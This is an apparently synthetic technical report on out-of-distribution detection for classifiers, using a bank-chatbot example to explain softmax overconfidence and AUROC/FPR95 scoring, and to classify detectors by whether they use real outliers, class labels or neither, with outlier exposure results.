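# Out-of-distribution detectors classified by the data they assume: real outliers, class labels, or neither

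## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is usually used with a classifier, a model that sorts images or texts into a fixed list of categories, and flags inputs that belong to none of them.

A bank's chatbot might recognise ten intents, or kinds of request, such as asking about a blocked account, a bill balance or an interest rate, or changing a PIN. If a customer asks what day a water bill is due, none of the ten intents fits. A program that can only choose from those ten will still choose one, so the customer gets a balance or a payment form instead of the due date.

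Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) ran a test much like this in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* They took fifteen banking intents from a public collection of chatbot requests, kept ten, and deliberately held out five similar ones, including "bill due". In one trial they blanked out the words that messages about due dates and messages about balances most often share (bill, pay, need, know, due), which left little more than "what day" and "my water". The language model RoBERTa, trained on the ten intents, still assigned what remained to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84.

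Messages that express one of the ten intents are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning they come from the same source as the data the system was built for. The water-bill question is an OOD input, or outlier, meaning it comes from some other source. The most important outliers here fit none of the known classes.

### Why the forced choice can be confident and wrong

A neural classifier works in stages. It first turns the message into a long list of numbers, its internal features; the models in the banking study produce 768 of them. A final layer then combines the features, using weights learned in training, into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means more support for that class. Last comes the softmax function, which converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

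$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the bank had only three intents, and a message produced logits of 4.0 for "account blocked", 1.0 for "PIN change" and 0.5 for "interest rate". Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to about 59, so the probabilities are 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. These three probabilities always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "something else".

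Subtracting six from every logit gives −2.0, −5.0 and −5.5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If low logits for every class mean that the message matches no class well, softmax discards that information.

The exponential worsens this by turning a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, it gave the most probable digit a probability of 91%.

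### Kinds of outlier

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift means that an input belongs to a new class, as with the water-bill question or a photograph of a car shown to a classifier of animals. Covariate shift means that the style or source of the input changes but its class does not. A customer who types "yo my acct is locked??" is still asking about a blocked account. A drawing of a dog still belongs to the dog class, though a network trained on photographs will probably misclassify it.

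Definitions differ on whether a detector should flag the drawing. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), the source of the drawing, counts dogs that look very unlike the training dogs as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, treats a blurry dog as ID because its correct label is still one of the training classes. Most research takes the second view and tries to detect semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse any input that departs from its training data.

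Experimenters sometimes treat inputs as outliers even when the classifier's classes fit them. In one of their text tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and used product reviews as outliers, although product reviews can also be positive or negative.

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the ID data. Far OOD inputs are very unlike it, usually in both style and content. Near OOD inputs look similar to it but come from a different dataset. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) introduced the term "adjacent OOD" for inputs from held-out classes of the same dataset as the ID data.

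| Outlier | Text: the bank's chatbot | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Far | A request about an online TV service | A handwritten digit, for a classifier of animals and vehicles |
| Near | A question meant for an insurer's help desk | An apple or a bottle, for the same classifier |
| Adjacent | "When is my bill due?", held out of the same collection of messages | A face with an expression absent from training, where the same face may appear in training with another |

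A detector for a digit classifier can reject colour photographs without distinguishing one digit from another. Adjacent outliers rule out this shortcut because they come from the same domain as the known classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a test on satellite pictures in which the known classes might include residential and industrial land, and the outliers forests and rivers. Every picture is a satellite picture, so the detector can only identify the outliers by their content. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this kind of test before it had a name, holding out five of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts.

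None of these labels has a fixed boundary. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the image benchmark, list small grey pictures of clothing as near OOD for a digit classifier, while Valdenegro-Toro lists the same pictures as far. In text, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) puts held-out news categories in its near group, and *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for text classification, has four grades that run from held-out sibling intents to gibberish. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* found grouping by meaning too ambiguous and instead sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so near outliers are harder on that benchmark by construction.

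The terms "anomaly detection" and "open-set recognition" can confuse newcomers to OOD detection. Anomaly detection generally treats all normal data as a single class. For example, a camera system that looks for scratches on a production line does not need to tell one normal item from another. Open-set recognition is in practice the same problem as OOD detection, but its researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes and discourage the use of extra training data.

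### A score and a threshold

A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the system raises an alarm, and the chatbot might transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, the system keeps the classifier's answer.

New detectors nearly always differ from earlier ones in $S$. It can use the probabilities, the logits, the distance between an input's features and those of the training examples, or a separate model. The options depend on whether the builder has real outliers, class labels for the ID data, or neither. The builder chooses the threshold separately, based on how serious a false alarm is compared with a miss.

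The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its favourite class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

For the logits 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the MSP is 0.926. A vaguer message with logits of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 has exponentials of 3.32, 2.46 and 1.49, so its MSP is 3.32 / 7.27, or 0.457. A low MSP suggests that a message is OOD, so the MSP has to be reversed to give an OOD score, for instance as 1 − MSP. The two messages then score 0.074 and 0.543, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag the second.

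This number can be useful even though noise can get 91%, because the detector only needs noise to score differently from real data. If real digits typically get 99%, then 91% is low.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten messages

Researchers usually compare OOD scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the fraction of outliers flagged against the fraction of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

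Here are ten messages to the bank, with invented values, sorted by OOD score.

| Message | Truth | MSP | OOD score (1 − MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my account blocked? | ID | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Please freeze my account | outlier | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Pay my electricity bill | ID | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| I need new cheques | ID | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| What interest do I get? | ID | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Change my PIN | ID | 0.85 | 0.15 |
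| What did I spend on food in May? | ID | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cancel my TV subscription | outlier | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | outlier | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| asdf qwer | outlier | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Four outliers and six ID messages make 24 pairs. The last three outliers each outscore all six ID messages, which gives 18 pairs in the right order. "Please freeze my account" outscores only the question about the blocked account, which adds one. The AUROC is 19/24, or 79%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

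Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the digit classifier that gave noise 91% confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%. Outliers that resemble the training data tend to be harder to detect. When they tested a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, its MSP separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%, but blog posts, which read more like newspapers, with only 61%.

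A high AUROC can also hide failures on individual images. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on the pictures of clothing, and scored each image by how evenly the network spread its probabilities across the classes. The AUROC was 97%, but the network still gave some of the clothing images very low uncertainty.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the system keeps 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of outliers that the system accepts as normal, so lower is better. Ninety-five per cent of six messages is 5.7, so the threshold in this example has to let all six ID messages through, which puts it just above 0.30. The detector then catches the last three outliers but accepts the request to freeze the account. It has accepted one outlier in four, so FPR95 is 25%.

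### The same name for two measurements

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but authors disagree about which class is positive. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) both treat ID inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is therefore the one calculated above, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs.

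In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) treat outliers as the positive class. They set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers in image tests, or 90% in text tests, and count how many ID inputs the detector wrongly flags as outliers.

The two conventions give very different results on the bank's ten messages. Under the second, catching 95% of the four outliers means catching all four, including "Please freeze my account" at 0.03. The threshold therefore drops to 0.03, and the detector wrongly flags five of the six ID messages. With the same scores, its FPR95 is 25% under the first convention and 83% under the second, entirely because of that one confident outlier.

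As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, AUROC stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed, because every pair keeps the same order. FPR95 can change, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) warns that metrics with the same name in different papers can be different metrics. OpenOOD, for example, defines the positive class as ID in its 2022 paper and as OOD in its 2023 paper.

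For a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report that plain MSP has an FPR95 of 34.9%. When the detector catches 95% of the outliers, it also wrongly flags about a third of ordinary images. The figure would be easy to misread as meaning that the detector misses about a third of the outliers.

From here on, FPR95 means the share of outliers accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. For results under the other convention, this report gives the false-alarm rate and the share of outliers caught.

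## Three classes of detector, defined by the data they use

Lang and colleagues divide OOD detectors for text into three classes by the data they use: methods with OOD data, methods with no OOD data but with class labels for the ID data, and methods with neither. A bank that wants its chatbot to catch the water-bill question could use the first class if it has a file of old messages that the chatbot could not handle, the second if it has only messages that staff have sorted into the ten intents, and the third if it has only unsorted banking messages.

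An outlier-trained detector learns from ID messages and real outliers together. The simplest version adds an eleventh class, "none of these", and fills it with the failed messages. Another version trains a separate classifier to distinguish ID messages from outliers. Outlier exposure (OE) keeps the ten classes and trains the model to be uncertain on a large auxiliary set of outliers. In every version, the builder assumes that future outliers will differ from banking messages in some of the same ways as the training outliers. Lang and colleagues point out that language allows endless combinations, so no collection of outliers covers them all, and a small collection can bias the detector. For example, training on requests about TV subscriptions may do little to help the detector catch requests about due dates.

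A label-only detector learns from the sorted messages alone. It is usually an ordinary classifier with an OOD score, such as the MSP, computed from its outputs or features. This approach assumes that whatever separates the known intents from each other will also reveal an unknown one, for instance by leaving the probabilities spread over several intents. In the ten-message example, that assumption failed for "Please freeze my account" because the message closely resembled one particular intent. Lang and colleagues describe this class as the main focus of research.

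A label-free detector learns from messages that have not been sorted into classes. It estimates which messages are common and flags the improbable ones, assuming that outliers fall where normal messages are rare. It also suits systems that have no classes, such as translation programs.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

It would be convenient to have a method that needed no assumption and simply worked, given enough training data. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), proved that there is none. They measured a detector's error as

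$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outliers in the traffic, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on ID inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of outliers accepted. OOD detection counts as learnable, for a given set of situations, if a single method comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in all of them once it has enough ID data.

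Two invented banks show why this fails. They have identical training data, in which 90% of messages read "Change my PIN" and 10% read "Help with my water bill". Everyone who sent the second message wanted the balance, which is a known intent. Half of the messages in each bank's live traffic are outliers. At the first bank, every outlier reads "What is the capital of Peru?" At the second, every outlier reads "Help with my water bill" and comes from a customer who wants the due date.

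| What the detector does with "Help with my water bill" | Errors at the first bank | Errors at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 0% | 50% |
| Flags it | 5% | 5% |

Accepting the message is right at the first bank, but at the second it lets every outlier through. Flagging it rejects a tenth of the ID messages, or 5% of all traffic. No detector can do better at the second bank, but at the first this error is avoidable. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two banks. A million more messages would come in the same proportions at both, and the class labels don't help, because every training copy of the message is labeled "bill balance" at both.

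Real outliers would help only if they came from the right source. If both banks trained on the same file of questions about Peru, their training sets would still be identical, and the second bank would still have no warning about due dates.

In this example, the same words can be ID or OOD. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when ID and OOD data never overlap, at least for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* to detectors of any complexity, and to a weaker standard of success in which the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case. The difficulty without overlap is that a finite sample does not reveal where normal data end.

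Suppose a healthy engine gives vibration readings of 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1, and a later reading is 2.5. Healthy engines might produce anything from 1 to 4, in which case 2.5 is normal, or only values very close to those three, in which case it is a fault. The first three readings fit both possibilities and infinitely many others.

Suppose faulty readings always lie more than 0.7 away from every healthy one. Then 2.5 must be healthy, because it is only 0.6 from the healthy reading 1.9. Under this assumption, a detector can accept anything within 0.7 of a training reading and flag the rest. It will never accept a fault, though it may wrongly flag a healthy reading such as 4.0. These false alarms become rarer as more healthy readings are added to the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this rule works whenever such a gap exists, and that other assumptions, such as sufficiently smooth probability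 densities, can also make detection learnable.

They suggest that existing detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have such helpful properties. A gap is plausible for far OOD inputs, and Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the ID data in both class and style. It is much less plausible for adjacent outliers such as "When is my bill due?", which shares most of its words with a question about the balance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives further impossibility results, using a theory fitted to the field's usual evaluation metrics.

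Good results on one set of outliers therefore don't guarantee good results on another unless the assumption behind them holds there too. A detector may still do well on any given set.

### Earlier divisions by data, and the word "unsupervised"

Researchers classified detectors by the data they use long before the term "OOD detection" was in use. *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) distinguished three approaches. The first uses no prior knowledge and picks out the most remote points in a dataset. The second learns from examples labelled normal or abnormal. The third models only normal behaviour or, in a few cases, only abnormal behaviour.

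They argued for modelling normal behaviour partly for practical reasons, since sabotaging an aircraft engine to record how a faulty one runs would be extremely costly. They also warned that a classifier trained on known frauds may miss a new method of fraud, whereas a model of normal behaviour will detect it if it falls outside the normal boundary. However, that model needs training data that cover the full range of normal behaviour.

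Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) made a similar division in *Anomaly Detection* between supervised, semisupervised and unsupervised methods. Supervised methods train on both normal and anomalous examples, while semisupervised methods train only on normal ones. Unsupervised methods use unlabeled data and rely on anomalies being rare, so they produce many false alarms when anomalies are common.

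A "label" in that scheme marks an example as normal or anomalous, not which of ten intents a message expresses. A bank with messages sorted by intent and a bank with clean but unsorted messages would therefore both be semisupervised. The scheme of Lang and colleagues separates the two, as does *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which groups earlier work on text by the same three combinations of outliers and class labels.

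"Unsupervised" also has other meanings. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for summarisation and translation systems, uses the word for training without any knowledge of outliers. MSP is unsupervised in that sense, although its classifier needs a class label for every training example. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses it for training data that nobody has filtered, which may therefore include anomalies.

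The term "semi-supervised" is also ambiguous. Chandola and colleagues use it to mean training on normal data alone. Hofmann and colleagues use it for a method that can train with or without outliers, and Salehi and colleagues observe that OE closely resembles what other researchers call semi-supervised anomaly detection. The terms "label-only" and "label-free" at least indicate which data the detector lacks.

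In their survey, Yang and colleagues sort methods by how they produce a score rather than by the data they use. The score can come from a classifier, an estimate of probability density, distances, or the error in reconstructing an input. Methods that produce scores in the same way can therefore belong to different data classes. For example, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, taking the cloud's spread into account. It gives a label-only detector when each intent has its own cloud, and a label-free one when all banking messages form a single cloud.

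*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods first by access to the model. Some methods change how the model is trained, others work on a trained model, and methods built on large pretrained models form a separate group. This puts MSP applied to a trained classifier in a different group from a classifier retrained to keep its logits at a fixed norm, though both need only labelled ID data. The division is useful to someone who cannot retrain the model, but the examples a detector's builder had matter more for judging how it will handle unfamiliar outliers.

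### Two questions, four cells

The builder may have real outliers, class labels for the ID data, both, or neither.

| | Class labels for the ID data | No class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real outliers | Outlier-trained: a classifier with ten intents and "none of these" | Outlier-trained: a two-way classifier, unsorted banking messages against failed messages |
| No real outliers | Label-only: the MSP of a ten-intent classifier | Label-free: the probability of a message under a language model trained on banking messages |

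The three-class scheme merges the two cells in the upper row. Lang and colleagues describe their first class as having both labelled ID data and outliers, but note that OE has a version for unlabelled data. Hendrycks and colleagues included that version from the start. In one set of experiments, they used a language model for the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, with Wikipedia text as auxiliary outliers. The text had no class labels, but a language model predicts each word from a fixed vocabulary, so they trained it to spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary when given an outlier. For models that estimate the probability of a whole input, they used a different objective, which trains the model to give ID data a higher probability than the outliers.

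AP-OOD is a recent example. A summariser has no list of classes, but its builder can still train AP-OOD on ordinary news articles and any available auxiliary outliers. Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to work with few outliers, because large and varied collections can be hard to find, for instance when translating from a less widely spoken language.

A builder who trains a detector on real outliers makes the same assumption about unseen outliers with or without class labels, so putting both kinds of detector in one class is reasonable if the classification is about that assumption. The grouping can mislead when someone compares results. If an intent classifier trained with Outlier Exposure (OE) beats a language model trained on unlabeled messages, the advantage may come from the outliers or from the labels. To find out which, an experimenter has to add them one at a time.

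### Cases that are hard to classify

Some detectors use outliers to choose their settings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters each image before computing the MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ODIN's developers tuned the constant and the size of the alteration for each source of outliers.

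Lang and colleagues list ODIN among the label-only methods, presumably because its classifier never trains on an outlier. That seems right for the method, since its settings can be chosen in other ways. According to Yang and colleagues, a later variant, Generalized ODIN, sets the size of the alteration using ID data. But a result obtained by tuning on the test outliers is not label-only, since a builder without those outliers could not have reproduced it. Hendrycks and colleagues also had a setting to tune, the weight of the outliers in training, and they used separate validation outliers to keep the test sources unknown.

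The same distinction applies to thresholds. ID data is enough to set a threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, but setting one that catches 95% of outliers requires a sample of them.

Pretrained language models learn from such broad text that it may already include the "outliers" in a test. Wu and colleagues raised this concern about detectors that use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They compared a pretrained GPT-2, fine-tuned on ID text, with a model trained from scratch on the ID text alone. With film reviews as the ID data, the fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 92.7% and the model trained from scratch reached 96.6%. On a collection of chatbot requests, the figures were 89.8% and 91.7%. Leaked outliers could explain the fine-tuned model's lower scores, but the comparison doesn't establish this, since pretraining changes much else about a model.

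A detector pretrained on leaked outlier texts is still label-free, because nobody marked those texts as outliers. Pretraining trained the model to predict them, which tends to make them look normal, whereas Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a detector to make outliers look abnormal.

Surveys disagree about how to classify such detectors. Wu and colleagues trained a new model on in-distribution (ID) text to imitate the fine-tuned one, and they place the resulting detector closest to methods that use neither outliers nor labels. Lang and colleagues list it under methods that use ID labels, but it uses none, so label-free is the better description.

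Zero-shot detectors need no ID examples. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can compare a photograph with the words "dog", "cat" and "truck", and a system can flag the photograph if it matches none of them well. The builder supplies only the class names. This is closest to label-only detection, because the list of known classes separates ID from OOD, but the fit is loose, since everything else comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues put large pretrained models in a separate category and subdivide it by how many examples are available. Lang and colleagues argue that extra sources of information still fit their scheme, because the information concerns either ID or OOD data.

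The surveys disagree most openly about how to classify generated outliers. One technique mixes the internal features of two messages with different intents and treats the result as an outlier. Wu et al. cite this work under methods with OOD data, and Chandola et al. similarly count training on artificial anomalies as supervised. By contrast, Lang et al. and Lu et al. place generated outliers under methods that have only ID data.

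The disagreement is about whether to classify detectors by their training procedure or by their training data. The procedure is the same as with real outliers, but the blend contains no information from outside the bank's own messages. Because the classes here are defined by data, a detector trained on the blend is label-only if it needs the class labels and label-free if it does not. If the generator starts from a few real outliers, as some methods do, the detector is outlier-trained.

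Methods that use borrowed text are easy to misclassify. Lang and colleagues also count sentences borrowed from other text collections as "pseudo" outliers and put the methods that use them in the label-only class. But Hendrycks and colleagues used such sentences for OE, which the same survey places in the class with OOD data. Borrowed sentences are real text from another source, so both OE and these methods belong with the outlier-trained detectors.

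Finally, a deployed chatbot collects unlabelled traffic that contains both banking messages and outliers. Yang and colleagues discuss methods that learn from such traffic under the heading of OE. Chandola and colleagues would call a detector unsupervised if it had only this traffic. Which description fits depends on how the bank uses the traffic. If the bank has a separate clean set of ID messages and uses the traffic to learn what outliers look like, the detector is outlier-trained, even though nobody has marked the outliers. If the bank instead treats all the traffic as normal and hopes the outliers are too few to matter, the detector is label-free with a contaminated training set.

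### Questions to ask of a paper

Titles and abstracts often leave a detector's real ingredients unclear. The sections on datasets, implementation and tuning usually answer the following questions.

1. Did any text or image from outside the ID data enter training, under whatever name? "Background", "auxiliary", "pseudo-OOD" and "open-domain" data can all be real outliers.
2. If the researchers generated the outliers, what did the generator start from: ID data alone, a few real outliers, or a model trained on outside data?
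3. How did they choose the settings and the threshold? If they used outliers, did these come from the same source as the outliers in the test?
4. Does the method need to know which class each ID example belongs to, or would it work just as well on an unsorted heap?
5. What did the base model train on before the researchers got it, and could that material include the test outliers?
6. Did anyone check that the supposedly normal training data contained no outliers?
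7. If the paper compares its detector with another, did both have the same outliers, labels and pretrained model?

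## Training on real outliers

The three designs for an outlier-trained detector are a two-way classifier, an extra "none of these" class and outlier exposure. They differ in what the model learns to do with a failed message, but all three have to handle next month's requests, some of which will be for things that are not in the bank's file.

### Three designs

For a two-way classifier, the builder marks every banking message "in" and every failed message "out", ignores the intents, and trains a model to predict the mark. With unlimited data and perfect training, its output for an input $x$ would be

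$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})+p(x\mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

Suppose one kind of message makes up 3% of banking messages and 1% of failed messages, and the builder trains the detector on equal numbers of banking and failed messages. The ideal output for that kind of message is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. With three times as many outliers in training, the ideal output falls to 0.5. Every other message's probability falls too, but their order stays the same, so the ideal AUROC does not depend on the ratio of outliers to banking messages in training. The bank still needs an intent classifier for the messages that the detector lets through.

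The extra-class design uses one model to classify intents and detect outliers. The ten-intent classifier gets an eleventh output for "none of these", and the builder trains it by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a labelled example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. The detector can then use the probability of "none of these" as its OOD score, or it can check only whether any of the ten real intents has a high probability.

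Outlier exposure (OE) adds no output. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(U;f(x'))\big]$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of auxiliary outliers, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The function $H$ compares the model's prediction with $U$, the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$:

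$$H(U;f(x'))=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')$$

If a bank's model has three intents and gives an auxiliary outlier the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the outlier term is (0.105 + 2.996 + 2.996) / 3, or about 2.03. A flatter prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives about 1.17, and an even one gives the minimum, ln 3, or about 1.10.

The slope of this term with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus one third. For the confident prediction, the slope is +0.57 for the most likely class and −0.28 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If training succeeds, the three logits move towards equality, the MSP drops towards 0.33, and a detector that uses the MSP flags the message.

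Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values on noise and on ID images that they had scrambled, inverted or averaged together, and kept $\lambda$ low enough to leave classification accuracy almost unchanged. In most experiments they fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes through the ID images or two through the ID text. They found that $H(U;f(x))$ is a better OOD score than the MSP after this training, because it depends on the probabilities of all classes. For a 200-class image classifier tested on random noise, replacing the MSP with $H(U;f(x))$ raised the AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%.

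Without class labels, a language model can spread its probability over its vocabulary instead. For a model that estimates the probability of a whole input, Hendrycks and colleagues replace the outlier term with a margin loss:

$$\max\{0,\; m+\text{nll}(x_{\text{in}})-\text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

The negative log-likelihood (nll) is larger for inputs that the model finds less probable, and $m$ is the gap the builder wants between the nll of normal inputs and that of outliers. Suppose $m$ is 10, a banking message has an nll of 40, and an outlier has an nll of 43. The gap is 3, so the loss is 7. The loss falls to zero when the outlier's nll reaches 50 and stays there if the gap widens further. In the image experiment, $m$ was the number of pixels.

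### How far the designs estimate the same thing

These recipes look quite different, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that their ideal outputs combine the same two quantities. One is $q$, the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that a two-way classifier estimates. The other is $c$, the probability of the favourite class if the input is in fact ID. A high value of the following scores means "normal":

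- The two-way classifier gives $q$, and so does one minus the probability of "none of these".
- The extra-class model's highest probability for a real class is $q \times c$.
- The MSP of a model trained with OE is $q\,(c-1/K)+1/K$.

Here are three invented messages to the three-intent bank.

| Message | $q$ | $c$ | Extra class, best real intent | OE, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Change my PIN" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
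| "I need help with my account" (ID, but vague) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| "Pause my TV account" (outlier) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The two-way classifier easily separates the vague banking message from the TV request, scoring them 0.95 and 0.10. OE barely separates them because it trains the model to give outliers equal probability across the three classes, and the model's prediction for the vague message is already close to that.

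Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical case in which a classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, and its auxiliary outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is identical in every country, so the best prediction for that side assigns equal probability to every country. OE trains the model to make the same prediction for poker chips. The model then cannot distinguish that side of a euro from a poker chip, though a two-way classifier or a model with an extra class for outliers could easily do so.

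Including $c$ helps when later outliers are unlike the auxiliary ones. In that case $q$ may be badly wrong, but $c$ comes from the ID classes and does not depend on which outliers the builder collected. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $q \times c$ as the safest choice for an unknown situation.

They also compared the designs below, using the same network and training schedule for each. The ID data were CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the auxiliary outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers accepted. The average covers seven test sets not used in training. One of them, CIFAR-100, has similar small photographs in a hundred other classes.

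| Detector | Average of seven test sets | CIFAR-100 | Unused OpenImages photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | 53.0% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Two-way classifier | 19.6% | 77.5% | 0.04% |
| Extra class, "none of these" | 18.8% | 72.0% | 0.05% |
| Extra class, best real class | 16.5% | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| OE, MSP | 15.2% | 54.1% | 3.5% |

The designs perform similarly on average, and they are even closer across all five of the paper's combinations of ID data and auxiliary outliers, at 18% to 20% against 61% for the plain classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that classifiers with a "reject" class were less competitive than OE. When trained the same way, the two perform about equally well, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID data the "none of these" score beat OE, at 31.1% against 35.0%.

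The two-way classifier accepted more than three quarters of the near outliers in the CIFAR-100 column, compared with four in ten thousand photographs from the source it had trained against. A classifier that had never seen an outlier did better on the near outliers. The averages are low largely because some test sets are easy, such as two kinds of artificial noise on which the two-way classifier made no errors.

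That two-way classifier shared all its layers except the last with a ten-class classifier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two as separate networks, the two-way classifier's average FPR95 rose from 19.6% to 23.5%. Sharing also helped the ten-class classifier, whose MSP had an FPR95 of 29.3% although its own loss used only ID images. This second benefit disappeared when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. Lang and colleagues list a similar joint model for text from 2018.

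Joint training is useful for a bank with many unsorted messages, because the two-way half of the model can learn from ID examples that have no class label. When only a tenth of the ID images had labels, the joint model outperformed OE.

### The argument for exposure

Nobody expects a customer to send the bank a sentence from Wikipedia. The case for training on Wikipedia anyway rests on three premises:

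1. Auxiliary outliers teach a model cues that distinguish ID data from other data.
2. The same cues distinguish ID data from outliers of other kinds.
3. Learning the cues does not damage the model's performance on the inputs it was built for.

The ideal formula for $q$ supports only the first. It compares an input's density in the ID data with its density in the auxiliary data. If the input occurs in neither, both densities are zero and $q$ is undefined. A real network still outputs a number there, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and whether it extrapolates usefully has to be tested by experiment.

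In encouraging early experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on the text collections 20 Newsgroups (twenty discussion topics), TREC (fifty question types) and SST (positive and negative film reviews). They then fine-tuned the networks on sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on ten other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs.

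They treated the two Penn Treebank language models, one predicting words and the other characters, in much the same way. After fine-tuning on WikiText-2, each model had to distinguish short stretches of newspaper text from five kinds of web text, using the average improbability per word or character as the OOD score. The false-alarm rates below are the shares of ID texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 90% of outliers.

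| ID data | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |
| Penn Treebank, words | 81.2% | 99.2% | 48.5% | 1.0% |
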